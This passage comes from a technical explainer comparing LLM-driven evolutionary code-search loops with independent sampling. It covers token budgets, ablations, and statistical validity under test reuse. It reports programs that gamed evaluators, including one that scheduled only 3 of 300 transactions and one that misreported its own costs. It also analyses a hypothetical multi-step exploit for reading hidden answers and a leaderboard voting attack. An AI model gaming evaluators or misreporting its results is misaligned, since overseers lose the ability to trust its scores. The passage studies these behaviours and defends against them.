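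Comparing the methods by tokens instead of by candidates can reverse the result. The post office's 5,000 loop candidates matched about 22,000 one-shot draws, so the loop looked more than four times as efficient per candidate. But if each loop candidate used 5.7 times as many tokens as a draw, the same tokens would have produced 28,500 draws, and independent sampling would have been the better choice.

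Giving a loop and independent sampling the same number of model calls doesn't equalize their costs, because each call in the loop costs 3.3 to 4.4 times as much as a sampling call. The loop also makes 1.3 to 1.8 calls per candidate on average, because it retries failures and sometimes asks the model for advice on strategy.

Token counts can overstate how much more a loop costs than independent sampling, because model providers usually charge less for tokens a model reads than for tokens it writes, and most of a loop's extra tokens are ones it reads. Suppose an independent sample takes 1,000 tokens of reading and 4,000 of writing, and a loop candidate takes 23,000 of reading and 5,000 of writing. The loop candidate uses 5.6 times as many tokens, but if reading a token costs an eighth as much as writing one, it costs only 1.9 times as much.

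The sensible unit for comparing methods is whichever resource runs out first, and on some tasks tokens hardly matter. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) had several systems design scaffolds, which are sequences of model calls that work together to answer a question. Testing one scaffold typically costs $1 to $10, so they gave each system the same number of evaluations. For machine learning competitions, they gave each method 24 hours.

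### Independent sampling at equal tokens

For the control, Oved and colleagues drew 8,000 independent programs per task and scored them with the loops' evaluator. One lucky draw could distort the result, so they calculated the expected best of n samples exactly. Put the N scores in the pool in ascending order, from x₁ to x_N. A random selection of n samples has x_j as its best when the other n − 1 all come from the j − 1 samples below it. The expected best is therefore

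Σ x_j × C(j − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a.

The researchers treated the loops the same way. When k runs share a budget of B tokens, each run gets B/k. For each k, they took each run's best score after B/k tokens, calculated the expected best score among k of the 40 runs, and used the k that gave the highest result. Choosing k in hindsight slightly favours the loops, since ordinary sampling has nothing to tune.

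The table gives the loops' best score divided by the best score from independent sampling, as a range over the three systems.

| Task | Cost of a loop candidate, in samples | Ratio at equal candidates | Ratio at equal tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn (place points in a triangle so that no three form a small triangle) | 6.0 | 1.31–1.33 | 1.23–1.28 |
| Circle packing (fit 26 circles in a square with the largest total radius) | 4.6 | 1.02–1.04 | 1.01–1.04 |
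| Cloudcast (broadcast data between cloud regions cheaply) | 5.8 | 1.02–1.06 | 0.99–1.05 |
| Transaction scheduling | 7.2 | 1.03–1.04 | 1.02–1.04 |
| PRISM (schedule requests to language models) | 4.8 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

When both methods used the same number of tokens, the loops beat independent sampling by 5% or less in 11 of the 15 pairings of task and system, and by 23% to 28% in three, all on the Heilbronn problem. Sampling won the remaining pairing narrowly, within the margin of error.

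These ratios count only programs that complete the whole task. Before the researchers re-ran the winning programs, AdaEvolve seemed to beat sampling by a factor of 5.06 on transaction scheduling, but its winning program used an exploit that scheduled only 3 of the 300 transactions. Disqualifying incomplete schedules cut the ratio to 1.02.

That check mattered more than switching the unit from candidates to tokens, which moved the average ratio only from 1.09 to 1.07 and the number of pairings within 5% from 11 to 12. Sampling gains little from a sixfold larger budget because the best score among n samples grows slowly with n.

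A small percentage can still be a large gain. On circle packing, AlphaEvolve raised the record from 2.634 to 2.6358, an increase of less than 0.1%. EvoX and AdaEvolve beat sampling on the same task by 4%, a margin more than 50 times as large.

The test also favours sampling, as the researchers acknowledge. The comparison stops at 28 to 48 million tokens per task, the size of the sample pool, which is only about a fifth of what the loops used. Sampling had nearly stopped improving by then. The last doubling of the pool added nothing on circle packing, about 0.4% on PRISM and on transaction scheduling, 1.4% on Heilbronn and 3.6% on Cloudcast. The loops were still improving, so the near-ties don't rule out a longer loop doing better.

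The researchers repeated parts of the test with other models. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the loops beat independent sampling by 1% to 7% on circle packing and by 17% to 26% on Heilbronn, which suggests that the margin depends on the task. Results with Gemini 2.5 Flash suggest that it also depends on the model. On the three computer-systems tasks, Gemini's loops beat its own independent samples by 30% on average, and by 53% to 59% on Cloudcast, where gpt-5-mini's loops had barely won.

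### Separate runs or more rounds

Keeping the best of k runs is itself one-shot sampling, with whole lineages as the candidates. A loop's budget can therefore go to cumulative selection (more rounds per run) or to one-shot selection (more runs). *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) mapped this trade-off on a grid of 40 runs by 200 rounds, for the same tasks and systems as the token comparison. Each split needed no new runs, because the log of a 200-round run also records what it had found after 20 or 60 rounds.

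The table gives the best split they found for about 800 candidates, a tenth of the full budget, as runs × rounds.

| Task | EvoX | OpenEvolve | AdaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 4 × 196 | 36 × 22 | 7 × 115 |
| Cloudcast | 6 × 134 | 5 × 162 | 7 × 114 |
| Transaction scheduling | 4 × 198 | 13 × 60 | 19 × 40 |

On PRISM, EvoX did best with a few long runs and OpenEvolve with many short ones. With all 8,000 candidates, the best split used at least 32 runs in each of these nine cases, but the number of useful rounds varied from 40 to 171. A run's best score so far can't fall, so if the best split stops at 60 rounds, the other 140 rounds added nothing.

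The lowest figure, 40 rounds for AdaEvolve on transaction scheduling, is probably misleading. The September analysis kept every result the official evaluator accepted, including incomplete schedules, and AdaEvolve's top score came from an exploit it found early. The figure shows how quickly the loop found that exploit, and is weak evidence of how quickly it learned to schedule.

The ranking of the systems also changed with the number of runs. On Cloudcast, EvoX came last with one run and first with 40, but some of that lead may be false because the October audit found that EvoX's best Cloudcast program misreported its own costs. Heilbronn is a cleaner case because its evaluator checks that outputs are valid. AdaEvolve led there with one run, scoring 0.0304 to EvoX's 0.0296, but EvoX led with 40 runs, scoring 0.0352 to AdaEvolve's 0.0350.

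If an engineer gives a loop one long run, a poor result may therefore come from a bad split rather than from the loop itself. The researchers know of no way to predict the best split without trying the grid, but once the runs exist, trying it with the replay method takes little compute.

### Repeated runs and repeated scores

When successes are rare, a few runs are unreliable evidence of how well a method works. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2023) introduced FunSearch, Google DeepMind's predecessor to AlphaEvolve. On its hardest problem, only 4 of 140 experiments reached the record result. Five runs of that experiment would all fail about 87% of the time.

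Comparisons between small groups of runs are equally fragile. ShinkaEvolve, an open-source program evolution system, comes with a circle-packing prompt full of expert hints. Gideoni and colleagues found that the system reached its published result in all three runs with that prompt and in one of three with a plain prompt. If the prompts made no difference, four successes in six runs would still split this way by chance one time in five. The hints may well matter, since the same prompt made two simpler methods do worse, perhaps because its advice addressed ShinkaEvolve's typical mistakes. A fair test gives every method the same prompt, though its wording may still suit one method better than another.

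When the evaluator is noisy, the winner also needs to be re-evaluated. Gideoni and colleagues used ShinkaEvolve, an older system called ADAS, and independent sampling to design scaffolds for answering questions from a mathematics contest. They scored each scaffold on 30 questions, asking each question three times. The winners of all three methods lost more than 10% in accuracy on the following year's questions, while a simple majority vote over several answers, which had not been selected for its score, lost about 5%. When the researchers asked every question ten times, the gap between ShinkaEvolve and independent sampling disappeared. A run of ShinkaEvolve's scaffold had a 0.49 chance of beating a run of the scaffold from independent sampling.

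They propose scoring all candidates on a small set of questions, then re-scoring only the best 20% on a larger set. This takes about half as much evaluation as using the larger set for every candidate. When they made this change and compared whole distributions of scores, independent sampling found a better scaffold than any the three methods had found before.

### Removing one ingredient at a time

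If a loop beats the control, the gain might come from selection, inheritance, feedback in the prompt, or another part of the system. Researchers separate these causes with ablations, which are runs of the same system with one part removed.

FunSearch's ablation tested each version five times on a single combinatorics problem, with up to about 2.5 million programs per run. The version without evolution, which gave the model the original prompt every time, never found a full-sized solution, while the complete system found one in two of its five runs. Two successes against none would happen 22% of the time if the methods were equally good, but the complete system also had the higher average score. Two other versions, one with a single population instead of several and one without a code template, also failed in all five runs.

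In 2025 Google DeepMind ran a similar ablation on AlphaEvolve, using faster matrix multiplication and the kissing number problem, which asks how many equal spheres can touch a central one. The version without evolution repeatedly gave the model the same starting program. With three runs per target, it did clearly worse than the full system on both tasks for the same share of the compute budget. Matrix multiplication seems to suit a loop well, since one set of improvements took 15 successive mutations.

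*CodeEvolve* (2025) compares its full system with a plain evolutionary loop and with a version without evolution. The full system did best in every case, and on packing 26 circles the plain loop needed more than twice as many evaluations to match it.

A no-evolution version removes selection, inheritance and feedback together, so it can't show which of them helped. *Lineage Is Memory* has a better design for this because it separately varies whether a candidate inherits from a parent and whether the model sees feedback. It runs every combination ten times under the same budget cap and uses separate data for the final test.

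### Inheritance without selection on score

Gideoni and colleagues separated selection from inheritance with sequential conditioned sampling. This method generates 20 programs, runs them, and picks three at random from those that ran without failing. It puts those three and their scores in the prompt for the next 20. After ten generations it starts afresh, and at the end it returns the best program it produced across all runs. This is close to an unselected lineage followed by one round of best-of-n over every program generated.

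One experiment compared this method and plain independent sampling with ShinkaEvolve on nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve paper. Every method used Google's Gemini 2.5 models and had a budget of $20 per problem.

| Problem | Better score | ShinkaEvolve | Independent sampling | Sequential, no selection on score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality | lower | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
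| Second autocorrelation inequality | higher | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
| Uncertainty inequality | lower | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Erdős minimum overlap | lower | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 |
| Sums and differences of sets | higher | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Ratio of largest to smallest distance | lower | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 |
| Heilbronn triangles | higher | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
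| Kissing number in 11 dimensions | higher | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| Circle packing | higher | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |

The sequential method matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six of the nine problems, and independent sampling did so on four. Both counts include two problems on which all three methods tied. On the other seven, the sequential method won four and lost three, which is about what chance would produce. The researchers could also afford only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem. The result is good evidence that ShinkaEvolve has no large advantage at this budget, but weak evidence that the simpler sequential method is better.

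A method without selection on score in every round did not fall well behind, which suggests that this selection was not the main source of improvement. The evidence for inheritance is somewhat stronger, since the sequential method beat independent sampling on four problems, tied on three and lost on two. Its clearest win was by 9% on Heilbronn, the only problem on which Oved and colleagues' loops had large margins.

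Some selection remained, though. Programs that crashed could not become parents, and the model received three programs with their scores, so it could build on the best of them. The model may therefore have done some of the selecting itself.

The same pattern appeared in ten machine learning competitions, where the sequential method matched or beat AIDE, a system built for such contests, in six, and independent sampling did so in two. The baselines also had to debug each program until it ran, because first attempts almost always failed. With only 50 programs per problem, which gives a loop little time to accumulate improvements, both simple methods beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten other optimization problems.

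### Keeping only the best program

*Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (Beck, Ogren and Kobren, 2026) reports a more favourable result for selection. The method keeps only the best program so far. In each round a language model writes 64 or 512 edits of it, and the best edit replaces it if it scores at least as well. The method has no archive, never combines programs and doesn't change the model. It is nearly the plain loop that this subject began with, except that a worse edit can't replace the parent.

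One test compared a language-model loop with repeated sampling, in which the model always edits the original program, so improvements never carry over. Each method received the same number of model responses and three runs per task. The three tasks used different open-weight models, each with 20 to 32 billion parameters.

- On circle packing, only versions of Hill Sampling reached the top score. It got there even without the starting program and expert hints.
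- On the Erdős problem, the version with 512 edits per round scored best. Repeated sampling had a high average, but none of its runs matched Hill Sampling's best.
- On sums and differences of sets, the methods didn't differ significantly.

In longer runs, Hill Sampling reached 2.63598308 on circle packing in under five hours, a new record among published methods. On the Erdős problem, it reached 0.380898, slightly better than AlphaEvolve's 0.380923 but not as good as the 0.380876 of TTT-Discover, which uses a much larger model. These runs gave programs more time to execute than the comparison with sampling did, so they show what the method can reach but don't measure its advantage over sampling.

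Beck and colleagues then tried extending the method on the Erdős problem by keeping several top programs, adding random or deliberately dissimilar ones, running separate subpopulations, and showing the model the output of its code. None of these changes gave a significant advantage, and most made the results worse. Diversity had appeared to help in FunSearch's ablation, but that test used an older model and hundreds of times as many programs.

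They also tested a loop that carries gains forward in the model's weights. Evolution strategies make many copies of a model, add random noise to each copy's weights, score what the copies write, and shift the original weights toward the noise that scored well. On circle packing, this training raised the average score of the model's programs but lowered the maximum. The highest maximum came with the learning rate set to zero, where the copies still received random noise but the original weights never changed.

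Discovery depends on the best program, and an update that makes typical programs better can make exceptional ones rarer. The researchers tried to correct for this by scoring each noisy copy on the best of its eight outputs and by keeping the outputs from becoming too uniform, but repeated sampling from the unaltered model still beat the versions with noisy weights. Hill Sampling beat repeated sampling, and adding weight updates to it brought no improvement. This result doesn't carry over to iterated best-of-N training, which targets the distribution of winning outputs.

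### When each result applies

The studies disagree partly because they use different controls. Oved et al. and Gideoni et al. let the model write programs from scratch, while Beck et al. repeatedly sample edits to one starting program, so their control can only reach programs one edit away from it. That control is a fair test of whether carrying improvements forward helps, but a weaker test of whether an engineer needs a loop at all. One advantage is that both the loop and the control put a program in the prompt, so matching the number of responses probably comes close to matching tokens.

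The problem about sums and differences of sets shows how a starting program can limit a search. Beck and colleagues report that their starting program searched only whole numbers below 250, while the best known solutions are sparse sets with members that may run into the millions. Every method they tried reached the same top score, 1.1095. In Gideoni and colleagues' test, ShinkaEvolve also finished at 1.1095, while programs written from scratch reached 1.1237. The loops may have been stuck at the same local optimum, which fresh samples sometimes avoided. When Beck and colleagues switched to another model, removed the starting code and mentioned the sparse solutions in the prompt, their score rose from 96% to 99% of AlphaEvolve's.

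The search space can also hide differences between methods by limiting the best result any of them can reach. On the uncertainty inequality, AlphaEvolve and all of Gideoni and colleagues' methods improved the known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521 and stopped. The researchers then rewrote the problem so that programs could search a larger class of functions, and all their methods reached 0.3482, a gain roughly 20 times as large. They also narrowed the search space in the packing problem by capping the radius of every circle at 0.1, and all three methods finished at 2.514. A tie at such a limit shows that each method had enough budget to reach it, but not that the methods search equally well.

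Comparisons at equal tokens also give mixed results for loops in general. *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (Sakarvadia, Ciccone and Raffel, 2026) compared 12 simple loops with parallel sampling on five tasks, using equal numbers of tokens. Several loops beat sampling on each task, but which ones did so changed with the task and the model. Sampling usually lost to the loops on a route-planning problem with 100 cities and usually beat them on circle packing. Picking the best of 12 loops after seeing the results makes loops look better than they would be in practice, because an engineer has to choose one in advance.

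The loops also produced less varied candidates over time, but adding rules to keep the candidates diverse didn't reliably raise the scores. The quality of a loop's first 15 candidates was a better predictor of its final score, so the researchers used part of each budget for parallel sampling and started the loop from the best results. On average across the 12 loops, this beat both pure sampling and loops that started without those samples. For three established systems, including OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, it raised final scores by 2% to 21% at the same total budget.

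Gideoni and colleagues concluded that elaborate loops add little, which fits tasks where a strong model's first attempts already score close to the maximum, and budgets too small for a long lineage. Beck and colleagues concluded that carrying the best program forward helps, which fits tasks where small edits keep improving the score, as on the easier toy landscapes. The Heilbronn problem seems to be one such task, as does matrix multiplication, which AlphaEvolve improved in 15 steps. Beck and colleagues' conclusion probably also fits weaker models, whose first attempts leave more to improve, though no study here varied model strength alone.

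An engineer who doesn't know which kind of task they have can start with independent samples and track the best score. More samples are worthwhile while that score keeps rising. Once it levels off, Sakarvadia and colleagues' results suggest starting a loop from the best samples. Their simple test for levelling off usually picked a near-optimal point to switch.

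## Why a single-round bound can fail over many rounds

Best-of-n makes any output at most n times as likely as it was in the source. This bound holds for each round of a loop, but applying it to the whole loop can mislead for three reasons. The limits multiply from one round to the next. The source changes as survivors replace their parents. And the scores become less trustworthy when a loop tests thousands of candidates on the same items.

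### Limits that multiply

Each round starts from the last survivor, so the per-round limits multiply. A loop that keeps the best of 100 children can make an outcome at most 100^T times as likely after T rounds as it would be in an unselected lineage. Likewise, a quantilizer's limit of 1/q for one round becomes (1/q)^T for T rounds.

If the developer retrains the model after each round to match the survivors exactly, selection compounds fully, because the top tenth of the top tenth is the top hundredth. Six rounds with q = 0.1 are then equivalent to one quantilizer that samples from the top millionth of the original distribution.

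Without inheritance, the limits from each round add. Ten rounds of 500 draws from an unchanged source are 5,000 draws, which make an exploit at most 5,000 times as likely as a single draw would. When each round starts from the last survivor, the limits multiply, so the limit for ten rounds of 500 children is 500^10, or about 10^27.

The table shows how quickly a loop uses up a safety margin. It assumes that an exploit appears in an unselected lineage once in 10^12 runs and that the engineers will accept a rate of one in 1,000, so selection can make the exploit up to 10^9 times as likely before it exceeds their limit.

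| Selection in each round | Limit per round | Rounds before the guarantee runs out |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 2 | 2 | 29 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 10 | 9 |
| Best of 100, or quantilizer with q = 0.01 | 100 | 4 |
| Best of 5,000 | 5,000 | 2 |

If the odds may rise at most 100-fold over 50 rounds, each round may multiply them by only 100^(1/50), or about 1.097. A quantilizer within that limit can discard only the worst 9% of candidates in each round. Best-of-2 sampling can multiply the odds by up to 2 per round, so its bound over 50 rounds is 2^50, or about 10^15.

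The same mistake occurs with limits on edit size. Some loops rewrite a language model's standing instructions, and their designers cap the size of each edit. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, uses such caps in production but warns that a limit per iteration is not a cumulative limit, since many small edits can add up to a great deal of information about the test. Wahi therefore recommends recording the total length of the instructions and the cumulative change.

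### An exploit that takes three steps

Whether a loop gets close to the limit of 100^T depends on whether the score rewards the intermediate steps.

Suppose the answers to the post office's test images sit in three files that the programs aren't supposed to open. Each file gives the location of the next, so a program has to open them in order. A newly written program has a 1 in 100 chance of opening the first file, and the same chance of opening each later file once it has opened the one before. About one new program in a million therefore carries out the full exploit of opening all three.

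If each draw has a 10^−6 chance of finding the target, a single round of 5,000 draws finds it about 0.5% of the time, since 1 − (1 − 10^−6)^5,000 is about 0.005. The n-fold bound gives the same figure.

Now suppose that each file raises the score, and that each round of the loop produces 100 children, which inherit access to whatever their parent can open. The chance that at least one child in a round opens the next file is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. Opening each file takes 1/0.63, or about 1.6 rounds on average, so opening all three takes about 4.7 rounds, or fewer than 500 candidates. The loop finds the full exploit within five rounds 74% of the time and within ten rounds 99% of the time. One-shot sampling would need about 693,000 draws for an even chance of finding it.

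The single-round bound holds in every round. In the first round, the exploit has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of surviving. But once the survivor can open two files, each of its children completes the exploit with probability 1 in 100. The bound allows selection to multiply that probability by up to 100, which would make the exploit certain to survive, so the bound no longer rules anything out. The engineers' estimate of one in a million was correct for the original source, but it is 10,000 times too low for the survivor.

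The loop has an advantage only because individual steps are rewarded. Suppose instead that the answers are in one locked file, and a program has to find the file, find the password and use it. The first two steps don't raise the score. If the loop replaces a parent only with a child that scores higher, and nothing else improves the score, a child must make all three steps at once to replace its parent, so 50 rounds of 100 children do no better than one round of 5,000.

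| How 5,000 candidates are spent | Chance of finding the exploit |
|---|---|
| One round of 5,000 | 0.5% |
| 50 rounds of 100, each step scores higher | over 99.9% |
| 50 rounds of 100, only the last step scores, parent replaced only by a higher score | 0.5% |
| 50 rounds of 100, only the last step scores, random child survives a tie | about 15% |

In the last row, where all the children tie, a random survivor carries the first step forward in about 1% of rounds instead of 63%. Taking the three steps one at a time is still much faster than making them all together, provided that later edits don't undo the earlier ones. A loop that accepts ties can therefore drift across a plateau toward an exploit that its scores don't reward until the end.

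The example also assumes that the three steps happen independently and by chance. But a language model edits deliberately, and if it has worked out how the evaluator stores the answers, it might write all three steps at once far more often than once in a million.

The example suggests that an engineer checking the source before starting a loop should look for partial exploits. A sample of 5,000 single programs would almost certainly contain no complete exploit, but about 50 of the programs would open the first file.

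### Reusing the same test items

The exploits described so far relied on flaws that the evaluator had before the search began. A loop can also make an initially sound evaluator unreliable by repeatedly using the same test items.

A score on a finite test set is partly luck, because a candidate may happen to suit its items. This luck stays small if all the candidates are fixed before anyone sees a score. With 10,000 yes/no items and 1,000 such candidates, a standard bound gives 95% confidence that every score is within 2.3 percentage points of the candidate's true accuracy. The guarantee no longer holds when scores influence which candidates come next. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014) began the systematic study of this problem in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, which examines how many questions an analyst can answer accurately from one data set when each question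 may depend on earlier answers. Using fresh data for every question would avoid the problem, but it multiplies the amount of data needed by the number of questions.

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, give a simple attack that shows how bad reuse can get. The attacker knows nothing about the right answers and sees only scores:

1. Submit 1,000 lists of random yes/no answers and note each score.
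2. Discard the lists that score below 50%.
3. For each item, take the majority answer among the remaining lists, and submit the result.

A stronger version keeps the lists that score below 50% and flips their answers, which turns a list that is wrong 50.4% of the time into one that is right 50.4% of the time. Dwork and colleagues use the same trick in an example that fits a linear model to pure noise.

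The score of a random list has a standard deviation of 0.5/√10,000, or half a percentage point. The best of 1,000 random lists scores 51.6% on average, which is 3.24 standard deviations above the mean of 50%.

The vote does much better, getting about 60% of the items right. A random list's accuracy differs from 50% by 0.4 points on average (half a point times √(2/π), the average absolute value of a standard normal variable). After inversion, a typical list is right on 50.4% of the items. On any one item, the 1,000 votes therefore split 504 to 496 for the right answer on average, a margin of 8 with a standard deviation of √1,000, or about 32. The majority is right when a standard normal variable exceeds −8/32, which happens 60% of the time. For k lists and n items, the gain over 50% is roughly √(k/n)/π as long as k is much smaller than n.

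| Random lists submitted | Best single list | Vote of all lists, inverting those below 50% | Either one on new items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 51.3% | 53.2% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 51.6% | 60.0% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 51.9% | 78.8% | 50% |

Blum and Hardt's original version, which discards the weaker half, scores about 57% with 1,000 lists. In both versions only the last submission depends on earlier scores, so a single step of adaptation produces the entire gain in score. A random list would reach 60% about once in 10^89 tries.

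Few engineers would submit random answers, but a weighted vote of this kind closely resembles boosting, a standard way to combine weak predictors into a strong one, as Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019) point out in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*. A loop that copies only its best child takes no such vote, but a loop that combines several parents, or shows a language model many earlier programs with their scores, could.

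The attack needs only scores, but a loop that can also read the test items doesn't need to learn gradually. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) proves this for programs that decide whether a study shows an effect. Its example is a program that copies a trusted program's decision on every stored study and declares an effect on all others. This program passes validation whenever the trusted program would, but for continuous data it gives a false positive on every new study where there is no effect. Validation can prevent this by using simulated studies drawn after the program is final.

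### Why benchmarks have held up better than that

People have reused some test sets for years without anything like a ten-point error. Kaggle, a machine learning competition platform, shows participants their scores on a public part of the test set and ranks them at the end on a private part. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, by Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, compared the two scores across 120 competitions and found little overfitting. Among the highest-scoring submissions, the effect was typically under one percentage point of accuracy. Most of the exceptions had a visible defect, such as a public test set with only 90 items, or one whose 4,000 items came from only seven people.

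In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two image-recognition benchmarks that researchers had used heavily for almost a decade. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. Newer models lost less accuracy than older ones, and the ranking of models hardly changed. If reuse of the old test sets had caused the drop, the newest models should have lost the most, because they had the most opportunity to adapt to the old images. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder.

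Overfitting is harder on ImageNet partly because it has 1,000 categories instead of two. Feldman and colleagues proved that the number of submissions needed to overfit by a given amount grows at least in proportion to the number of categories. Their best attack on ImageNet gained about 3 points from 5,000 submissions on 50,000 items. The vote in the yes/no example gained ten points with the same ratio of one submission for every ten items.

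Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, tested another explanation, that good machine learning strategies are simple. They had an AI agent search for a strong model using scores on a validation set, then compressed its strategy into a 32-token prompt. A fresh agent given only this prompt and the training data largely matched the first agent's results. The useful part of what the search had learned from the validation items therefore fitted into 32 tokens, which leaves little room for quirks of individual items.

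These findings describe people and agents who were trying to solve the task. When Bertran and colleagues gave agents access to the validation data and told them to maximize the validation score at all costs, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on unseen data at 38 of 102 checkpoints. Compressing those strategies removed the false gains. A loop that selects only on score falls somewhere between trying to solve the task and maximizing the score at all costs, and its developers may not know where.

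There is also some evidence of overfitting in ordinary competitions. Dwork and colleagues cited Kaggle in 2014 as clear evidence of overfitting, and *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) shows large gaps between public and private scores in several competitions. Small test sets are also reused far more heavily than ImageNet was. According to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026), the organizers of the ARC Prize, a reasoning competition, had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks by 2024, or about 100 per task. The formula for yes/no items doesn't apply to those tasks, but the organizers acknowledged the risk of overfitting.

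### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, reveals less about each submission. It reports a new, rounded score only if the submission beats the previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the previous best, so the participant learns only that the submission wasn't a clear improvement.

This helps because it limits the number of possible reply sequences. With a margin of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, there can be at most about 20 improvements, however many submissions arrive. Each reply sequence determines what a given participant would submit next, so all the submissions that could ever occur form one list that is fixed before anyone sees the test data. Ordinary statistics for fixed candidates therefore applies to the whole list, and the worst-case error grows only as the cube root of log(kn)/n, instead of as √(k/n).

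The Ladder defeats the voting attack for a related reason. Of 1,000 random lists, only about 7 would set a new record even if no margin were required (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000 is 7.5). A vote of seven record-setters scores about 52%, barely more than the best single list. Blum and Hardt ran the attack on 4,000 labels and found a strong bias under ordinary leaderboard scoring but only a small one under the Ladder. On 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle competition, the Ladder produced nearly the same ranking as the ordinary leaderboard.

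For 10,000 items and 1,000 submissions, the formal guarantee allows an error of more than 15 points, which is worse than the ten points the attack gains without any protection. The guarantee is still useful because the allowed error grows slowly. Increasing the number of submissions to 10,000 raises it by about one point, while the unprotected attack's gain rises to 29. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) improves the guarantee with a randomized version, whose error shrinks as n^−0.4 instead of n^−1/3. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports a weakness that causes severe overfitting when the test set is small, which is a concern for a loop that scores programs on 200 images.

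Two recent designs adapt the idea to automated loops. Bertran and colleagues return a single bit for each submission, indicating whether it beat the best so far. With 5,000 items and 50 submissions, they can be 95% confident that the first accepted model's score is within 2.4 points of its true accuracy, and the seventh's within 4.7. Their agents found models at least as good with this one bit as with full numerical scores.

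*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) introduces REUSE, which reveals to the loop only which candidate, if any, replaces the current system. REUSE divides its allowance for error among all possible histories, so it requires stronger evidence as their number grows. If p of the first t − 1 rounds ended in a replacement, and each round had K candidates, there are C(t − 1, p) × K^p possible histories.

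The drawback is that later improvements must be larger to pass. Suppose there are 10,000 items, eight candidates per round, a 5% chance of any error, and a candidate whose results differ from the current system's on 10% of items. By Sun and colleagues' formula, an improvement must be about 1.2 points to pass reliably in the first round, and about 4 points in round 200 after ten replacements. In their experiments, a language model revised a classification program for 200 rounds, and up to 20.7% of the replacements made by other methods were not real improvements. REUSE made no false replacements, and its final systems were within 0.04 points of the best alternatives.

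### Total trajectories or possible histories

Akhbari (2026), in *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems*, proposes a simpler approach, which is to count trajectories. A trajectory is the full record of one run, from the task to the output, so here it is equivalent to a candidate. Akhbari argues that the more trajectories a search ranks, the more likely the winner is one that the evaluator overrates, and calls this cost the overfitting tax. For an evolutionary loop, the count then includes every trajectory evaluated in any generation, so spreading a budget over more generations need not reduce this risk.

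The conclusion is right but too mild, because extra rounds can greatly increase the exposure. With 5,000 candidates in total, the chain-rule ceiling is 7.5 nats if they are all used in one round and 181 nats if they are split across fifty.

The total number of candidates is the right count when the error in each score is independent. If a noisy judge adds independent random error to each candidate's score, the largest error among 5,000 candidates averages 3.7 standard deviations of the noise. The winner's error can't average more than that, whether the candidates came in one round or fifty.

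Errors that children inherit, by contrast, accumulate over rounds. Suppose that in the earlier example, where each child's score is its parent's score plus a random change, half the variance of each change is real quality and half is evaluator error. Selection then raises the error as fast as the quality. After one round of 5,000, the winner's score is 3.7 standard deviations above the unselected average, of which 1.8 are error. After 50 rounds of 100, which use the same total number of trajectories, it is 17.7 standard deviations above, of which 8.9 are error.

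The voting attack is a second counterexample. It evaluates 1,001 trajectories, so the standard calculation gives a margin of error of 2.3 points, but its last score is off by 10 points.

Counting every candidate the loop could have produced under all possible histories does work, and both the Ladder and REUSE are based on this count. If each of 50 rounds keeps one of 100 children, and the loop learns nothing else from the test items, there are 100^50 possible lineages. This is also the largest factor by which an outcome can become more likely. The table applies the standard 95% margin to 10,000 yes/no items.

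| How the loop uses the 10,000 items | What the margin has to cover | Margin, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 candidates fixed in advance | 5,000 candidates | 2.5 |
| 50 rounds of 100, same items each round | about 100^50 possible candidates | 10.8 |
| 50 rounds of 100, a fresh set of 200 items each round | 5,000 candidates on 200 items each | 17.5 |

Reuse therefore widens the margin considerably, but under these conditions the margin is still narrower than it would be if the data were split into fresh sets. Bringing it back down to 2.5 points with reused items would take about 190,000 items. If the loop also receives exact scores or individual mistakes, the number of histories is larger and the margin is wider.

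### Bounds that still hold

A bound on the KL divergence between the loop's final outputs and the original source limits how much the evaluator's average error can change, whether the outputs came from one round of selection, fifty rounds, or retraining. Wahi derives this limit by applying to the evaluator's error the inequality that Aminian and colleagues applied to the true objective. If the error ranges over an interval of width M, its average can change by at most M√(KL/2) relative to the original source. But the engineer has to measure the total divergence directly, because adding up the per-round divergences can underestimate it, as it did for refitted best-of-10.

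In practice the bound allows very little optimization. It guarantees that the average error changes by at most a tenth of M only if the total KL is at most 0.02 nats. One round of best-of-2 can use 0.19 nats, and at that KL the bound permits a shift of 31% of M, although the true shift can't exceed 25% of M.

A small KL divergence doesn't prove that a policy is safe, because the bound limits only how much the error can change. In Wahi's counterexample, the source policy gives three outputs equal probability, and the evaluator overrates only the second. A policy that moves most of its probability to the first output is 0.28 nats from the source but less exposed to the error. Exposure increases under a policy only 0.013 nats from the source, because it gives slightly more probability to the second output.

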